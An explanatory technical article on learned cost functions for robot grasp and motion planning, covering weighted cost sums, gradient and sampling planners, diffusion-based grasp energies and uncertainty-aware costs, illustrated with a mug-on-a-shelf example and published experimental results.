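# Learned Cost Functions in Robot Grasping and Motion Planning: Safety and Reliability

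## What a cost function does when a robot plans a grasp

In robot motion planning, a cost function gives each candidate grasp or motion a number, and the planner looks for the candidate with the lowest one. Engineers used to write cost functions by hand, for example as a formula whose value rises when the arm moves jerkily or overlaps a wall. They now often fit part of the function to data, usually with a neural network, and that part is called a learned cost. (A learned reward is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The planner tries to minimize the sum of the learned and hand-written costs, so an error in the learned part can change which motion the arm carries out.

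In this example, a robot arm must take a mug from a cluttered shelf, with boards above and below the mug and other dishes on both sides. The gripper has two fingers, and the camera shows only the front of the mug.

### Joint angles, poses and trajectories

The arm's configuration, written q, is the list of its joint angles at one moment. The Franka Panda, an arm common in research laboratories, has seven joints, so its q is a list of seven numbers. The configuration space is the set of all such lists. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) explains that planners work in this space because it represents the whole arm as a single point and obstacles as regions that the point must avoid. However, the boundaries of those regions have no simple formula, even when the obstacle is as plain as a shelf board.

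Whether the fingers close around the mug depends on the pose of the end effector (here the gripper), meaning its position and orientation. Three numbers fix the position and three more fix the orientation. The set of all such poses is called SE(3). Forward kinematics is the function φ that turns a configuration q into a pose φ(q), using the lengths of the arm's links and the placement of its joints. Finding a configuration that produces a given pose is harder. The arm has seven joints and only six numbers to match, so it can usually reach the same grasp with its elbow in many different places, some of which would make it collide with dishes.

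A trajectory τ is a sequence of configurations q₁, q₂, …, q_T, from where the arm is now to where it should end. Trajectory optimisation means planning by repeatedly adjusting the whole sequence to lower its total cost.

### The weighted sum

The total is normally a weighted sum:

J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Each c is one cost term and each w is a positive weight that an engineer chooses. In *SE(3)-DiffusionFields*, Urain, Funk and colleagues (2022) used such a sum to make an arm pick up a mug and set it down on a shelf, and they published every weight. They learned only the grasp term from data, training it as a diffusion model, a technique relevant to the case for smoother costs.

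| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp pose (learned) | How unlike a successful grasp the gripper's pose is at the moment of grasping | 1 |
| Smoothness | Squared change in joint angles from one waypoint to the next | 10 |
| Table collision | Depth of overlap between arm and table | 10 |
| Shelf collision | Depth of overlap between arm and shelf | 10 |
| Starting point | Distance of the first waypoint from the arm's present configuration | 10 |
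| Approach | Departure from a straight approach to the grasp | 10 |
| Consistent hold | Change in the gripper's pose relative to the mug between picking and placing | 1 |

The grasp term scores a gripper pose in SE(3), while the planner adjusts joint angles q. Forward kinematics φ maps the joint angles to a pose, so the cost of a configuration is E(φ(q)), where E is the learned score. Urain and colleagues compute the collision terms by covering the arm with imaginary spheres. A sphere of radius r whose centre is a distance d from the nearest obstacle surface has cost max(0, r − d), which is zero when the sphere is clear of obstacles and grows with the depth of overlap.

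In a sum like this, a plan can violate any requirement if it does well enough on the others. Suppose that a sphere of radius 5 cm has its centre 3 cm from the shelf board. The overlap is 2 cm, or 0.02 m, and with a weight of 10 it adds a penalty of 0.2. If the motion that strikes the board leads to a grasp whose learned score is better by 0.3, that advantage outweighs the penalty and the planner prefers that motion. A real overlap usually involves several spheres and several waypoints, which increases the penalty. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues call requirements of this sort soft constraints. A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy whatever its total cost.

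Choosing the weights is partly a matter of judgement. When Urain and colleagues moved from the shelf task to one with a mug hidden among boxes, they halved the grasp weight to 0.5 and doubled the collision weights to 20. They list the difficulty of weighting many terms as a limitation of the method.

### Two ways to find a low cost

A gradient-based planner starts from a rough trajectory, often a straight line in configuration space, and asks how J would change if each joint angle at each waypoint moved a little. The answers together form the gradient, ∇J. The planner then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

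τ_new = τ_old − α∇J(τ_old)

where α sets the size of the step. Because J is a sum, so is its gradient. In a single step the shelf term may lift the forearm off the board while the grasp term turns the wrist towards the mug's handle, and the smoothness term spreads both changes over the neighbouring waypoints. Urain and colleagues also add some random noise at each step, which shrinks as the optimisation proceeds. On the real arm they ran 800 trajectories in this way and executed only the cheapest.

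The method needs a cost with a usable slope, because where the cost is flat, the gradient is zero and the trajectory doesn't change. Gradient planners also get stuck in local minima, where no small change improves the motion even though a much better one exists elsewhere, so the result depends heavily on the starting guess.

Sampling planners do without slopes. A common choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out in a few lines of pseudocode. It repeats three steps:

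1. Draw a batch of candidate motions at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Compute the cost of each candidate and keep the few cheapest.
3. Refit the centre and spread of the distribution to the candidates kept.

After several rounds, the planner returns the centre of the distribution as its plan. The cost does not have to be smooth or even continuous. But a Gaussian has only one peak, even when there is more than one good way to grasp an object, such as a mug by its handle or its rim. *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans* (2025) reports that the sampling distributions eventually collapse onto one local minimum. That minimum may be a poor one if the early rounds produce few workable plans.

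Sampling also takes more computation as the number of quantities to choose grows. *Learned Differentiable Physics for Planning with and Designing Deformable-manipulation Tools* (Cugito and Allen, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated problem in which four grippers squeeze a lump of dough, with 48 numbers to set. CEM drew 64 candidates per round and kept 8. Given equal time, the gradient planner came within 1.35 mm of the target shape on average and CEM within 3.37 mm. CEM needed 21 times as long to match the gradient planner on 9 of 20 runs, and on 7 runs it had not done so after 100 rounds. Cugito and Allen produced the target shape with the same learned model that both planners used, so their comparison measures how fast each planner lowers a cost, not whether real dough would end up in that shape.

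### What engineers learn, and from which data

The main reason to learn the distance to collision is speed. Some planners grow a path through randomly chosen configurations and must check each piece for contact. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues attribute 90% of the computing time to these checks. The usual hand-made tool is a signed distance function, which gives the distance from a point to the nearest obstacle surface and is negative inside the obstacle. It measures distances in the room, whereas the planner works in joint angles. *Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators* (2026) therefore uses a distance in configuration space, which is how far the joints can turn before some part of the robot touches a given point. A network computes many such distances at once, along with their gradients.

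*Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) also uses a neural network to estimate distance, because an exact formula is hard to derive. If the true distance from a configuration to the nearest collision is d, every configuration closer to it than d is collision-free, so a single accurate query gives the planner a ball of safe configurations. If the network overestimates d, some configurations in the ball may collide with the shelf. Some planners limit this risk by using the learned check only during the search and testing the finished path with exact geometry.

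Grasp quality poses a different problem because the robot cannot see the far side of the mug. Classical analysis uses the contact points and friction to calculate whether the fingers can resist an outside push. Newbury, Gu and colleagues (2022), who reviewed 85 papers in *Deep Learning Approaches to Grasp Synthesis*, object that this analysis assumes full knowledge of the object's shape and material, while a robot has only partial and noisy sensor data. A network can learn from past grasps to estimate how likely a new one is to succeed. Newbury and colleagues call this confidence "quality" and note that researchers have not agreed on a definition. The planner samples candidate grasps, assigns lower costs to those with higher confidence, and sometimes refines the best. Urain and colleagues trained an energy-based model only on successes, about 90,000 simulated grasps of 90 mugs. This type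 of network gives low numbers (energies) to inputs resembling its training examples and high numbers to others.

Other goals, such as "put the mug where it is in this photograph," are easy to show but hard to express in coordinates. One approach uses a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. Many world models predict a compressed description of the next camera image, a list of numbers in a latent space. The cost is then the distance between the predicted description and that of the goal photograph. The model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned the effects of actions from about 62 hours of robot video with no labels for task or success. Its developers tested it on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, using CEM with 800 candidates and 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. The arms grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. In a plot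 for one simple reaching movement, the cost varied smoothly, and the lowest-cost action had the right direction but only about half the correct length. *DUET-DINO* (2026) adds a wrist camera to the side camera and sums the distances computed for each.

A small distance in latent space does not always mean progress, yet CEM ranks its candidates only by this distance (*Supervise What Decides Success*, 2026). Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested the plain distance in a simulated task where a ball must pass through a doorway to reach its goal. It often favoured positions that looked close to the goal but lay on the wrong side of the wall, and the planner succeeded in 27 of 50 cases. They then trained a small extra network on the order of observations in earlier runs, assuming that later observations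 in a successful run are nearer the goal. Success rose to 49 of 50. The world model and the planner settings stayed the same, so the gain came from the cost alone. A ball in a flat room is much simpler than an arm at a shelf, but a gripper just under the board holding the mug could mislead the plain distance in the same way.

The remaining source of data is people. Inverse optimal control runs the planning problem backwards: it takes motions that a person has demonstrated and looks for a cost under which those motions would be cheap. The historical example is guided cost learning, from Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*. They assume that a demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability

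p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

so that expensive motions become exponentially rarer. Z adds up exp(−c(τ)) over every possible trajectory, and for a real arm nobody can compute that sum exactly. The method estimates it from motions that the robot tries itself. It alternates between updating the cost and improving the robot's policy, the rule that turns the robot's state into motor commands.

For each of two tasks, people guided a PR2 robot's arm by hand 25 to 30 times. The robot learned to put a plate into a dish rack every time, and the learned cost also worked for new positions of the rack slot. In the second task, pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept learning cost and policy together for each new cup position. When Finn and colleagues froze the cost and optimised a new policy against it, success fell to 34%. Their explanation is that the demonstrations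 cover only a small part of the task's possible variation, so the cost describes good pouring only near the examples. A more basic problem is that many different costs fit the same demonstrations equally well.

*Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists hand-crafted costs and manual tuning among the weaknesses of classical planners. The cost that Finn and colleagues wrote by hand for the dish rack produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate.

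### Three kinds of harm

The cracked plate is an example of damage to the object. The mug could be damaged by a grasp that slips or squeezes too hard, and the grasp term is the most likely cause. In a collision, the arm hits the shelf, another dish or a person because the estimated distance was too large or other terms outweighed it. The arm can also do the wrong task without hitting or damaging anything. It may lift the sugar bowl beside the mug and set it down safely because the goal cost was lowest there. A remedy for one of these harms may not prevent another. An exact collision check, for example, would stop the arm from hitting the shelf but not from picking up the sugar bowl.

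Engineers have responded with three lines of research, which a single robot can combine. Some try to learn a cost whose values and slopes still guide the planner far from the training examples. Others estimate the uncertainty in the learned cost so that the planner can avoid motions where it is high. A third group enforces safety outside the cost, through hard constraints or a filter that checks each action before the arm carries it out.

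## The case for learning a smoother and better cost

A planner searches for a motion with a low cost. The argument for better training is that if the chosen motion drops a mug, either its cost was wrong or the cost function's gradient led the planner to a bad motion. Both are faults in the cost function, so engineers should fix it.

The best support comes from experiments that change only the cost, such as the ball-and-doorway task, where a learned goal cost nearly doubled the number of successes. A better cost can also help the robot find a grasp that picks up the mug, whereas a safety check can only stop the arm before it hits the shelf.

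### Why a grasp classifier makes a poor cost

A grasp classifier is a network that takes a gripper pose and estimates the probability p that the grasp will succeed. Engineers usually train it with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each successful example and −log(1 − p) for each failed one. Using −log p as the planner's cost seems natural.

This loss treats all failed grasps alike, however close they came to succeeding. Suppose one failed grasp has the fingers 2 cm from the mug's handle and another has them 30 cm away in empty air. Both are labeled "failure", and the loss is lowest when the network gives both a p near zero. The loss doesn't reward the network for rating the nearer grasp slightly higher, yet a gradient planner needs that difference to compute which way to move. Urain and colleagues describe the result as large plateaus where the slope is either zero or noisy.

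The formula for the slope shows the same thing. A classifier computes p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) from a raw score f, so

∇p = p(1 − p)∇f

and where p is 0.001, the slope of p is about a thousandth of the slope of f. Using −log p as the cost removes that shrinkage, since its gradient is −(1 − p)∇f. But training gave f itself no reason to slope towards the handle from far away.

Urain and colleagues tested a classifier with the same architecture as their own model, trained with a penalty to make its gradients smoother. It still gave no useful direction far from good grasps. In one simulated test, the planner adjusted an arm's joint angles from 100 starting points to grasp a mug without touching the table. With the classifier as the cost, 3% of the starting points led to a successful grasp, compared with 62% with the cost that Urain and colleagues proposed. When only the lowest-cost result of the 100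 was used, the success rate was 77% with the classifier and 88% with their cost. The classifier could recognise a good grasp when the planner ended near one, but it couldn't guide the planner there from most starting points.

### Learning the slope from spoiled grasps

In 2022, Urain and colleagues proposed an alternative, SE(3)-DiffusionFields, which trains the slope of the cost function directly. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. Its training set of 90,000 simulated mug grasps contains no failures.

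Training begins by spoiling good grasps. The method takes a successful pose H and displaces the gripper at random:

Ĥ = H · Expmap(ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σₖ²I)

ε is a list of six random numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The exponential map, Expmap, turns them into a rigid movement, so Ĥ is still a valid pose. The spread σₖ takes a series of values, from one that barely moves the fingers off the handle to one that can put the gripper well away from the mug.

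The network then learns the way back, using a technique called denoising score matching. The score is the gradient of the log-probability, an arrow pointing to where the data become denser. In ordinary coordinates, if noise moves a clean point x to x̂, the score is

∇ log q(x̂ | x) = −(x̂ − x)/σₖ²

which points from the noisy point straight back to the clean one. If the noise pushed the gripper 4 cm to the left, the target arrow points right. The training loss is the average distance between the network's arrow and the target arrow, over all grasps and all noise levels.

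The network's only input is the noisy pose, which could have come from many different good grasps, so it learns roughly the average of the directions back to them. Close to the handle, this average points to the nearest handle grasps, and further out it points towards the good grasps as a group. The large noise levels put training examples far from the mug, where a classifier's output is flat, and each of these examples has a direction to learn.

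A planner needs a number as well as an arrow, because it has to add the grasp term to the other costs and compare the finished candidates. Urain and colleagues therefore made the network output a single energy, E(H, k), and defined the score s as its downhill slope:

s(H, k) = −∂E(H, k)/∂H

Training adjusts E until its slope matches the target arrows. E then approximates, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of a pose among the spoiled successes. Low energy means a grasp resembles the successes in the training set, but E does not give a probability of success. Later researchers measured the model's calibration error. The network also learns to predict the signed distance from points around the gripper to the mug, because earlier work had found that learning the shape improves the grasps.

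To produce a grasp, the method starts from a random pose at the largest noise level and works down through the levels:

Hₖ₋₁ = Expmap(−(αₖ²/2) ∂E/∂H + αₖε) · Hₖ

The first term inside the brackets moves the gripper toward lower energy, and the second moves it randomly, with ε now drawn at unit spread. The step size αₖ shrinks along with σₖ. This procedure is called annealed Langevin sampling. At high noise levels, the energy is roughly one broad valley that brings the gripper near the mug. At low levels, separate valleys appear for the handle and the rim, and the gripper settles into one of them.

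In simulation, Urain and colleagues compared these grasps with those from three other methods. Their grasps succeeded slightly more often than those from the strongest alternative, which generated grasps with one network and refined them with a classifier. They had a clearer advantage in variety, matching the spread of the training set much more closely.

### Choosing the grasp and the motion together

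Most earlier systems chose a grasp first and then planned a motion to reach it. If the chosen grasp requires the elbow to pass through a shelf board, no amount of motion planning will help. Urain and colleagues instead gave each whole trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−J(τ, k)), the same exponential form as in guided cost learning. J is the weighted sum of all the costs, with the learned energy as its grasp term. The sampling rule for single grasps then carries over to trajectories:

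τₖ₋₁ = τₖ − (αₖ²/2)∇J(τₖ, k) + αₖε

The grasp can change along with the motion at every step, so a handle grasp that would press the forearm into the board can be replaced by one on the rim.

In a simulated task with a mug hidden among boxes, this joint planner needed 25 starting trajectories to match the success rate that the two-stage planner reached with 800. When Urain and colleagues replaced the energy with a classifier, it could not find solutions. Two-stage planning wastes samples on grasps the arm cannot reach. In the table-top test, turning the mug upside down put many grasps out of reach, and the share of sampled grasps that the two-stage planner could turn into successes fell from 46% to 12%. The joint planner's share fell from 62% to 49%.

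A real robot arm picked up a mug in the open in 20 of 20 trials, an upside-down mug in 18 of 20, and a mug among obstacles in 19 of 20. It also picked up a mug and placed it on a shelf in 20 of 20. These success rates were higher than in simulation. Urain and colleagues attribute this to the real scenes being easier, since they could not reproduce the simulation's floating obstacles in the laboratory.

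The results also depended on favourable conditions. A motion-capture system supplied the mug's pose, so the robot did not have to find the mug with its own camera. The model covered only mugs, although the real mug differed slightly from the one specified to it. People set the weights by hand. In an appendix, Urain and colleagues relaxed the first condition and worked from a point cloud, the set of surface points that a depth camera measures. Success remained high when they knew the mug's shape and estimated only its pose, but dropped sharply when they tried to estimate both by optimisation. A version with a network that takes the point cloud directly as input did much better, but not as well as the model given the shape and pose.

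### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*GraspGen* (Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2025), the best-known successor, also generates grasps by removing noise, but its network predicts the noise directly instead of learning an energy. Murali and colleagues found energy models too slow because the model's output has to be differentiated at every step. GraspGen needs 10 steps and works from a point cloud of an object that was not in its training data. Murali and colleagues also released 53 million simulated grasps for three kinds of gripper, which addresses the shortage of training data that Soleymanzadeh and colleagues list among the main obstacles to learned planning.

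GraspGen's grasps succeeded in 81.3% of trials on a real arm with a single depth camera, ranging from 90.5% for isolated objects to 71.4% on a shelf. That is lower than the 2022 figures, but the task was much harder. GraspGen also returned to two-stage planning. It passes its 100 best grasps to a separate motion planner, which discards those that collide or are out of reach, so it depends on many varied candidates.

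Bukhari, Wei and colleagues (2026) took this approach further in *Fast Generative Grasping via Lie Group-Constrained MeanFlow*. Their model, GraspMF, learns the average direction over a long stretch of the path from noise to grasp, so it can cover the path in five large steps. They trained it and several older models on the same ten categories of object, including mugs, bottles and hammers. They tested all the models in simulation on new objects from those categories and on objects from six unfamiliar categories, such as laptops and pencils.

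| Model | Success, familiar categories | Success, unfamiliar categories | Time for 100 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE(3)-DiffusionFields (2022) | 70.4% | 57.6% | 600 ms |
| Variational shape inference (2025) | 68.6% | 69.1% | 1,124 ms |
| GraspMF (2026) | 87.4% | 71.7% | 15.5 ms |

Better training helped: GraspMF beats the 2022 model by 17 points on familiar categories and 14 on unfamiliar ones. But its success rate still falls by almost 16 points from familiar to unfamiliar categories, which is no smaller than the older model's drop of 13. The shape-inference model has no such drop, though its success rate on familiar categories is lower. Success varied by about 20 points either way from object to object, so small differences in the table mean little.

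GraspMF is fast, but a planner can't add its output to a sum of costs, because Bukhari and colleagues replaced the part of the network that outputs an energy with one that outputs a pose. The shape-inference model from *Variational Shape Inference for Grasp Diffusion on SE(3)* (2025) is slower but still outputs an energy, so at the time of use an engineer can add a cost for contact between the gripper and the observed surface, and another that centres the object between the fingers.

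Other groups have extended the joint approach to longer tasks. In *Grasp, Handover, Rotate*, Yeung, Liu and colleagues (2026) planned tasks in which one arm picks up an object and hands it to a second arm, which sets it down. They used GraspGen's model and added, in the model's last three steps, the gradients of hand-written costs for collisions, joint travel and the handover. In 60 simulated tasks, 81.7% of the plans were free of collisions, compared with 58.3% for a method that samples and filters grasps.

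That comparison ignored collisions between the two arms. In a separate run that included them, the added gradients raised success from 41.7% to 63.3%. The simulator fixed the object rigidly to the gripper, so a slipping grasp could not count as a failure. GraspGen's average confidence in the first grasp fell from 0.89 to 0.81 as the other costs moved the gripper away from poses it scored higher. The two conditions that made the 2022 results easier to achieve also apply here. Yeung and colleagues assume perfect perception, and they tuned seven weights by hand, with values from 0.0001 to 0.3.

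*Differentiable Object Pose Connectivity Metrics for Regrasp Sequence Optimization* (Qin, Wan and Harada, 2026) uses an energy function to plan how a robot puts an object down and picks it up again with a different grasp. The function measures which grasps are possible when the object lies in a given pose. Adding the energies for two poses indicates whether one grasp would work for both, and the planner uses the gradient of the sum to improve the intermediate resting pose.

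Planners may also be starting to rely less on hand-written grasp terms. *Prior Evolution and Task Alignment for Aerial Grasping* (2026) describes an energy for a flying robot with an arm, learned from the outcomes of executed motions. The researchers first used this energy to judge finished plans, then put it into the planner without retraining, where it replaced their hand-set penalties on the gripper's position, velocity and orientation. The learned energy also reflects how the flying base and the arm move together, which penalties on the final grasp do not capture. The planner's other terms are still hand-written.

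GraspGen reports evidence that the grasp cost does not cause most failures. Murali and colleagues gave a motion planner known good grasps and the exact geometry of 100 cluttered simulated scenes. The planner still achieved only 65% of the grasps and completed 49.2% of the tasks. In some scenes the arm could grasp the object but had no free path to withdraw, in others the stable grasps were out of reach, and some problems the planner could not solve at all. A better grasp cost would not have prevented those failures, but a planner that chose the grasp and the motion together might have prevented some.

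### Training on what the planner proposes

A cost can be smooth and still be wrong, especially for inputs that the planner reaches but the training data do not cover. One remedy is to let the planner supply some of the training data. Guided cost learning did this in 2016, and its almond-pouring robot performed far worse when the researchers held the cost fixed.

GraspGen uses a classifier only to rank finished grasps, so plateaus do little harm because nothing has to follow the classifier's gradient. Ranking is necessary because a generator trained only on successful grasps also produces bad ones. When Murali and colleagues rebuilt SE(3)-DiffusionFields to work from point clouds and ranked its grasps by approximate likelihood, it did worse than every method with a trained ranker.

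The failed grasps in a widely used dataset were poor training examples for the classifier because they never overlap the object, whereas a typical generator mistake is to place the gripper slightly inside it. Murali and colleagues therefore ran the generator on about 7,000 training objects, with 2,000 grasps for each, simulated every grasp and trained the classifier on the outcomes. A classifier trained only on the dataset's examples had a 6.5% lower area under the curve, a summary measure of performance.

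They fixed another fault in a similar way. When the software that separates an object from its background included a few stray points, the model confidently proposed grasps on those points, which could have driven the gripper into a table or wall. After they added similar simulated errors to the training data, the model ignored the stray points.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, tests the approach with a planner that does follow the slope of the cost. The researchers tried a remedy for each of two possible reasons gradient planners do badly with world models. The planner may reach states that are missing from the training data, or the cost may be too rough to descend.

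Online world modelling addresses the missing states. It repeats three steps:

1. Take the start and goal of a recorded expert run, and let the gradient planner find a sequence of actions using the world model.
2. Execute those actions in a simulator and record the states that actually follow.
3. Add the result to the training data and train the model further.

The procedure adapts DAgger, an older method that retrains a robot's policy on situations the policy itself gets into, with corrections from an expert.

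Adversarial world modelling addresses the roughness, and it needs no simulator. It takes a recorded latent state z, an action a and the next state z′, and looks for small changes δ to the state and the action that make the model f predict worst. It then trains the model on those altered inputs:

min over θ of the average of max over δ of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and a fixed limit bounds each component of δ. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so the method picks a random change within the limits, takes one step in the direction that increases the error and cuts off whatever exceeds the limits. The target remains the recorded state z′, although a different action would really have led to a slightly different state. The model therefore learns to treat nearby inputs alike, which smooths the cost but can also blur real differences.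 With large changes to the latent state, success fell.

The researchers ran 50 trials per task. The table gives success rates for four of the tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, steering a ball through a maze, passing through a door in a wall, and reaching a target with a two-joint arm.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
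|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Two-joint arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training let the gradient planner match or beat the cross-entropy method (CEM) on all four tasks, in about a tenth of the time. On two further tasks, with rope and loose grains, the gradient planner matched or nearly matched CEM. Adversarial training also raised the success rate of a second world model, trained with a different method, from 72% to 82% on the block task. Plots of the cost showed a broader valley around the solution and fewer local minima.

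Online training raised the success rate only in the maze, and even there it did not narrow the gap between the model's predicted distance to the goal and the distance in the simulator. The researchers conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning work. That may be too strong, since they trained for only one pass on the new runs, which numbered between 500 and 6,000 per task. The same idea helped more in GraspGen, probably because GraspGen's classifier scores the output of a generator that no longer changes, so examples of that generator's mistakes stay relevant. A gradient planner optimizes against the retrained model and can find new errors in it.

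The researchers have not yet shown that adversarial training works on a physical robot at a useful speed. None of their tasks involves grasping an object in clutter, and the scores measure how well the planner reached its goal, so it would take separate evidence to show whether a smoother cost also makes an arm's motion safer.

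## The case for costs that report their own uncertainty

No training set contains every mug, every shelf and every posture of the arm, so even a well-trained cost function will sometimes be wrong. In a second line of research, the cost function therefore outputs an estimate of its own error along with each score. Without that estimate, the planner cannot distinguish a score of 0.2 based on thousands of similar grasps from a score of 0.2 for a grasp unlike any in the training data. The estimate lets the planner choose the grasp whose score is more reliable, and if no score is reliable, the planner can move the camera or leave the mug alone.

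### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sensor noise or ambiguity in the scene, and *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes it as irreducible even with infinite data. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model was trained on too little data or is too limited to fit the data it was trained on. More examples of the right kind reduce it.

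Suppose the camera sees only the front of a mug, so that any handle is hidden. Training on more mugs would not settle whether this one has a handle, but a second picture from the side might. If the mug is square and every mug in the training data was round, the network may guess the far side badly, and training on square mugs would help.

A lack of relevant training data is more dangerous for a planner than noise. If noise makes grasps of a certain kind fail one time in five, the training data contain those failures and a good estimate of success already includes them. If the data contain nothing like the grasp, the network still outputs an estimate, but its training gives no reason to expect that estimate to be accurate.

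### Where the mean and the spread come from

A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new input from the input's similarity to the training examples. A function called a kernel, κ, measures the similarity. Let X be the training configurations, y the distances to collision measured there, and η² the variance of the measurement noise. For a new configuration q, the prediction has a mean μ and a variance σ²:

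μ(q) = κ(q, X)[κ(X, X) + η²I]⁻¹ y

σ²(q) = κ(q, q) − κ(q, X)[κ(X, X) + η²I]⁻¹ κ(X, q)

The mean is a weighted combination of the measured distances. In the second formula, the first term is the uncertainty before any data are collected, and the second term is the amount by which the training examples reduce it. This reduction is large close to many examples and almost zero far from all of them, where σ returns to its starting value. The measurements y do not appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel σ depends only on where the training configurations lie.

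Das and Yip (2020) used this method in *Stochastic Modeling of Distance to Collision for Robot Manipulators* to estimate how far an arm is from an obstacle. The usual kernel compares joint angles directly, which measures similarity poorly because a small turn of the shoulder moves everything beyond it, while the same turn of the wrist moves very little. Their kernel instead uses forward kinematics to compare the positions of points along the arm. They trained on 500 noisy measurements from a simulated seven-joint arm that moves in a plane. With their kernel, the method had a mean squared error of 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the usual kernel, and was about 70 times faster per query than an exact geometric calculation.

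The choice of kernel affected safety as well as accuracy. In illustrations of a two-joint arm, the usual kernel gave high confidence at configurations on the edge of the obstacle. Das and Yip also used an optimiser to shorten paths while keeping a fixed clearance. At the worst point on each path, the arm's clearance averaged 0.12 units below the required value with the usual kernel and 0.06 units above it with theirs. A Gaussian process always produces a spread, but that spread is a poor guide to uncertainty if the kernel treats unlike configurations as alike.

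The planner can use the predicted distance's mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, to compute a cautious distance, μ − 1.64σ. If the model's assumptions hold, the true distance is greater than this 95% of the time. Das and Yip had the robot use the prediction wherever the cautious distance was positive and take direct measurements everywhere else. The robot switched to direct measurements as its arm reached a narrow gap between two obstacles.

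*SpringGrasp* (2024) models the object's surface with a Gaussian process, obtains a mean and variance for the distance from any point to that surface, and includes the uncertainty in the cost of a grasp. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) uses Gaussian processes to learn a constraint from demonstrations, then uses the uncertainty in that constraint to plan motions that meet a chosen probability of safety.

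The matrix in the formulas has one row for each training example, and inverting it takes much more computation as the data grow. Approximations exist, but for datasets with tens of thousands of grasps or more, most researchers use an ensemble, which is several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere, so their spread serves as a measure of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

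If each network i also predicts a noise variance σᵢ² along with its mean μᵢ, the two kinds of uncertainty separate:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first part estimates noise in the data, and the second estimates uncertainty due to limited training data. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses such an ensemble for a robot moving among pedestrians.

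An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation of a single network. Monte Carlo dropout takes less. It repeats one network's prediction many times, switching off a random subset of its units each time, and uses the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) aims to reduce the computation further for networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It uses the internal features of a single trained policy to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

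### The cautious cost

The simplest way to use the spread is to add it to the cost:

c_cautious = μ + kσ

Here k sets how much the planner avoids uncertainty. Suppose five networks score two ways to grasp the mug. They give the handle, which the camera can hardly see, costs of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45. They give the rim, which is in plain view, costs of 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34.

| Grasp | Mean μ | Spread σ | Cost at k = 0 | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 2 |
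|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rim | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The planner chooses the handle if it compares only the means. The choice changes when k reaches about 0.9, because k times the difference in spread then equals the handle's lead of 0.10. For a Gaussian process, k corresponds to a probability, as the factor 1.64 did above, but for five networks it doesn't, and engineers tune it by hand like the other weights. When a larger value is better, as with a distance or a success score, the planner subtracts the spread instead of adding it.

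A gradient planner also follows the slope of the spread, which tends to push the motion back towards the training data. *AVO* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a three-fingered hand that had to regrip a screwdriver and turn it by 90 degrees. The learned cost was an ensemble of 16 networks that predicted how far the screwdriver would end up from its goal. The planner added αμ + βσ² to its other costs, using the variance in place of the spread.

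In 50 simulated trials, the hand lost its grip in 4% of cases with no learned cost, 46% with a single network and 4% with the ensemble. The ensemble also made the turn more accurate, with a median error 43% smaller than that of the next best method. Hung and colleagues did not test the ensemble with β set to zero, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of penalising disagreement from that of averaging 16 networks. On a real hand, the planner dropped the screwdriver in 3 of 10 trials without a learned cost and in none with the ensemble.

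For multi-step tasks, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar objective. The planner multiplies the steps' predicted scores together and subtracts a weighted uncertainty term, such as the variance of an ensemble.

Other researchers have applied the same subtraction to the hidden side of the object. Duarte, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Shape Completion to Improve Grasp Quality*, used a network that fills in the surface a camera cannot see. They ran it 60 times with Monte Carlo dropout and measured how much each point moved from run to run. The spread was between 2 and 6 mm and usually largest on the far side. Each grasp then lost score in proportion to the total spread of the points between the fingers:

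S′ = S − W Σσ

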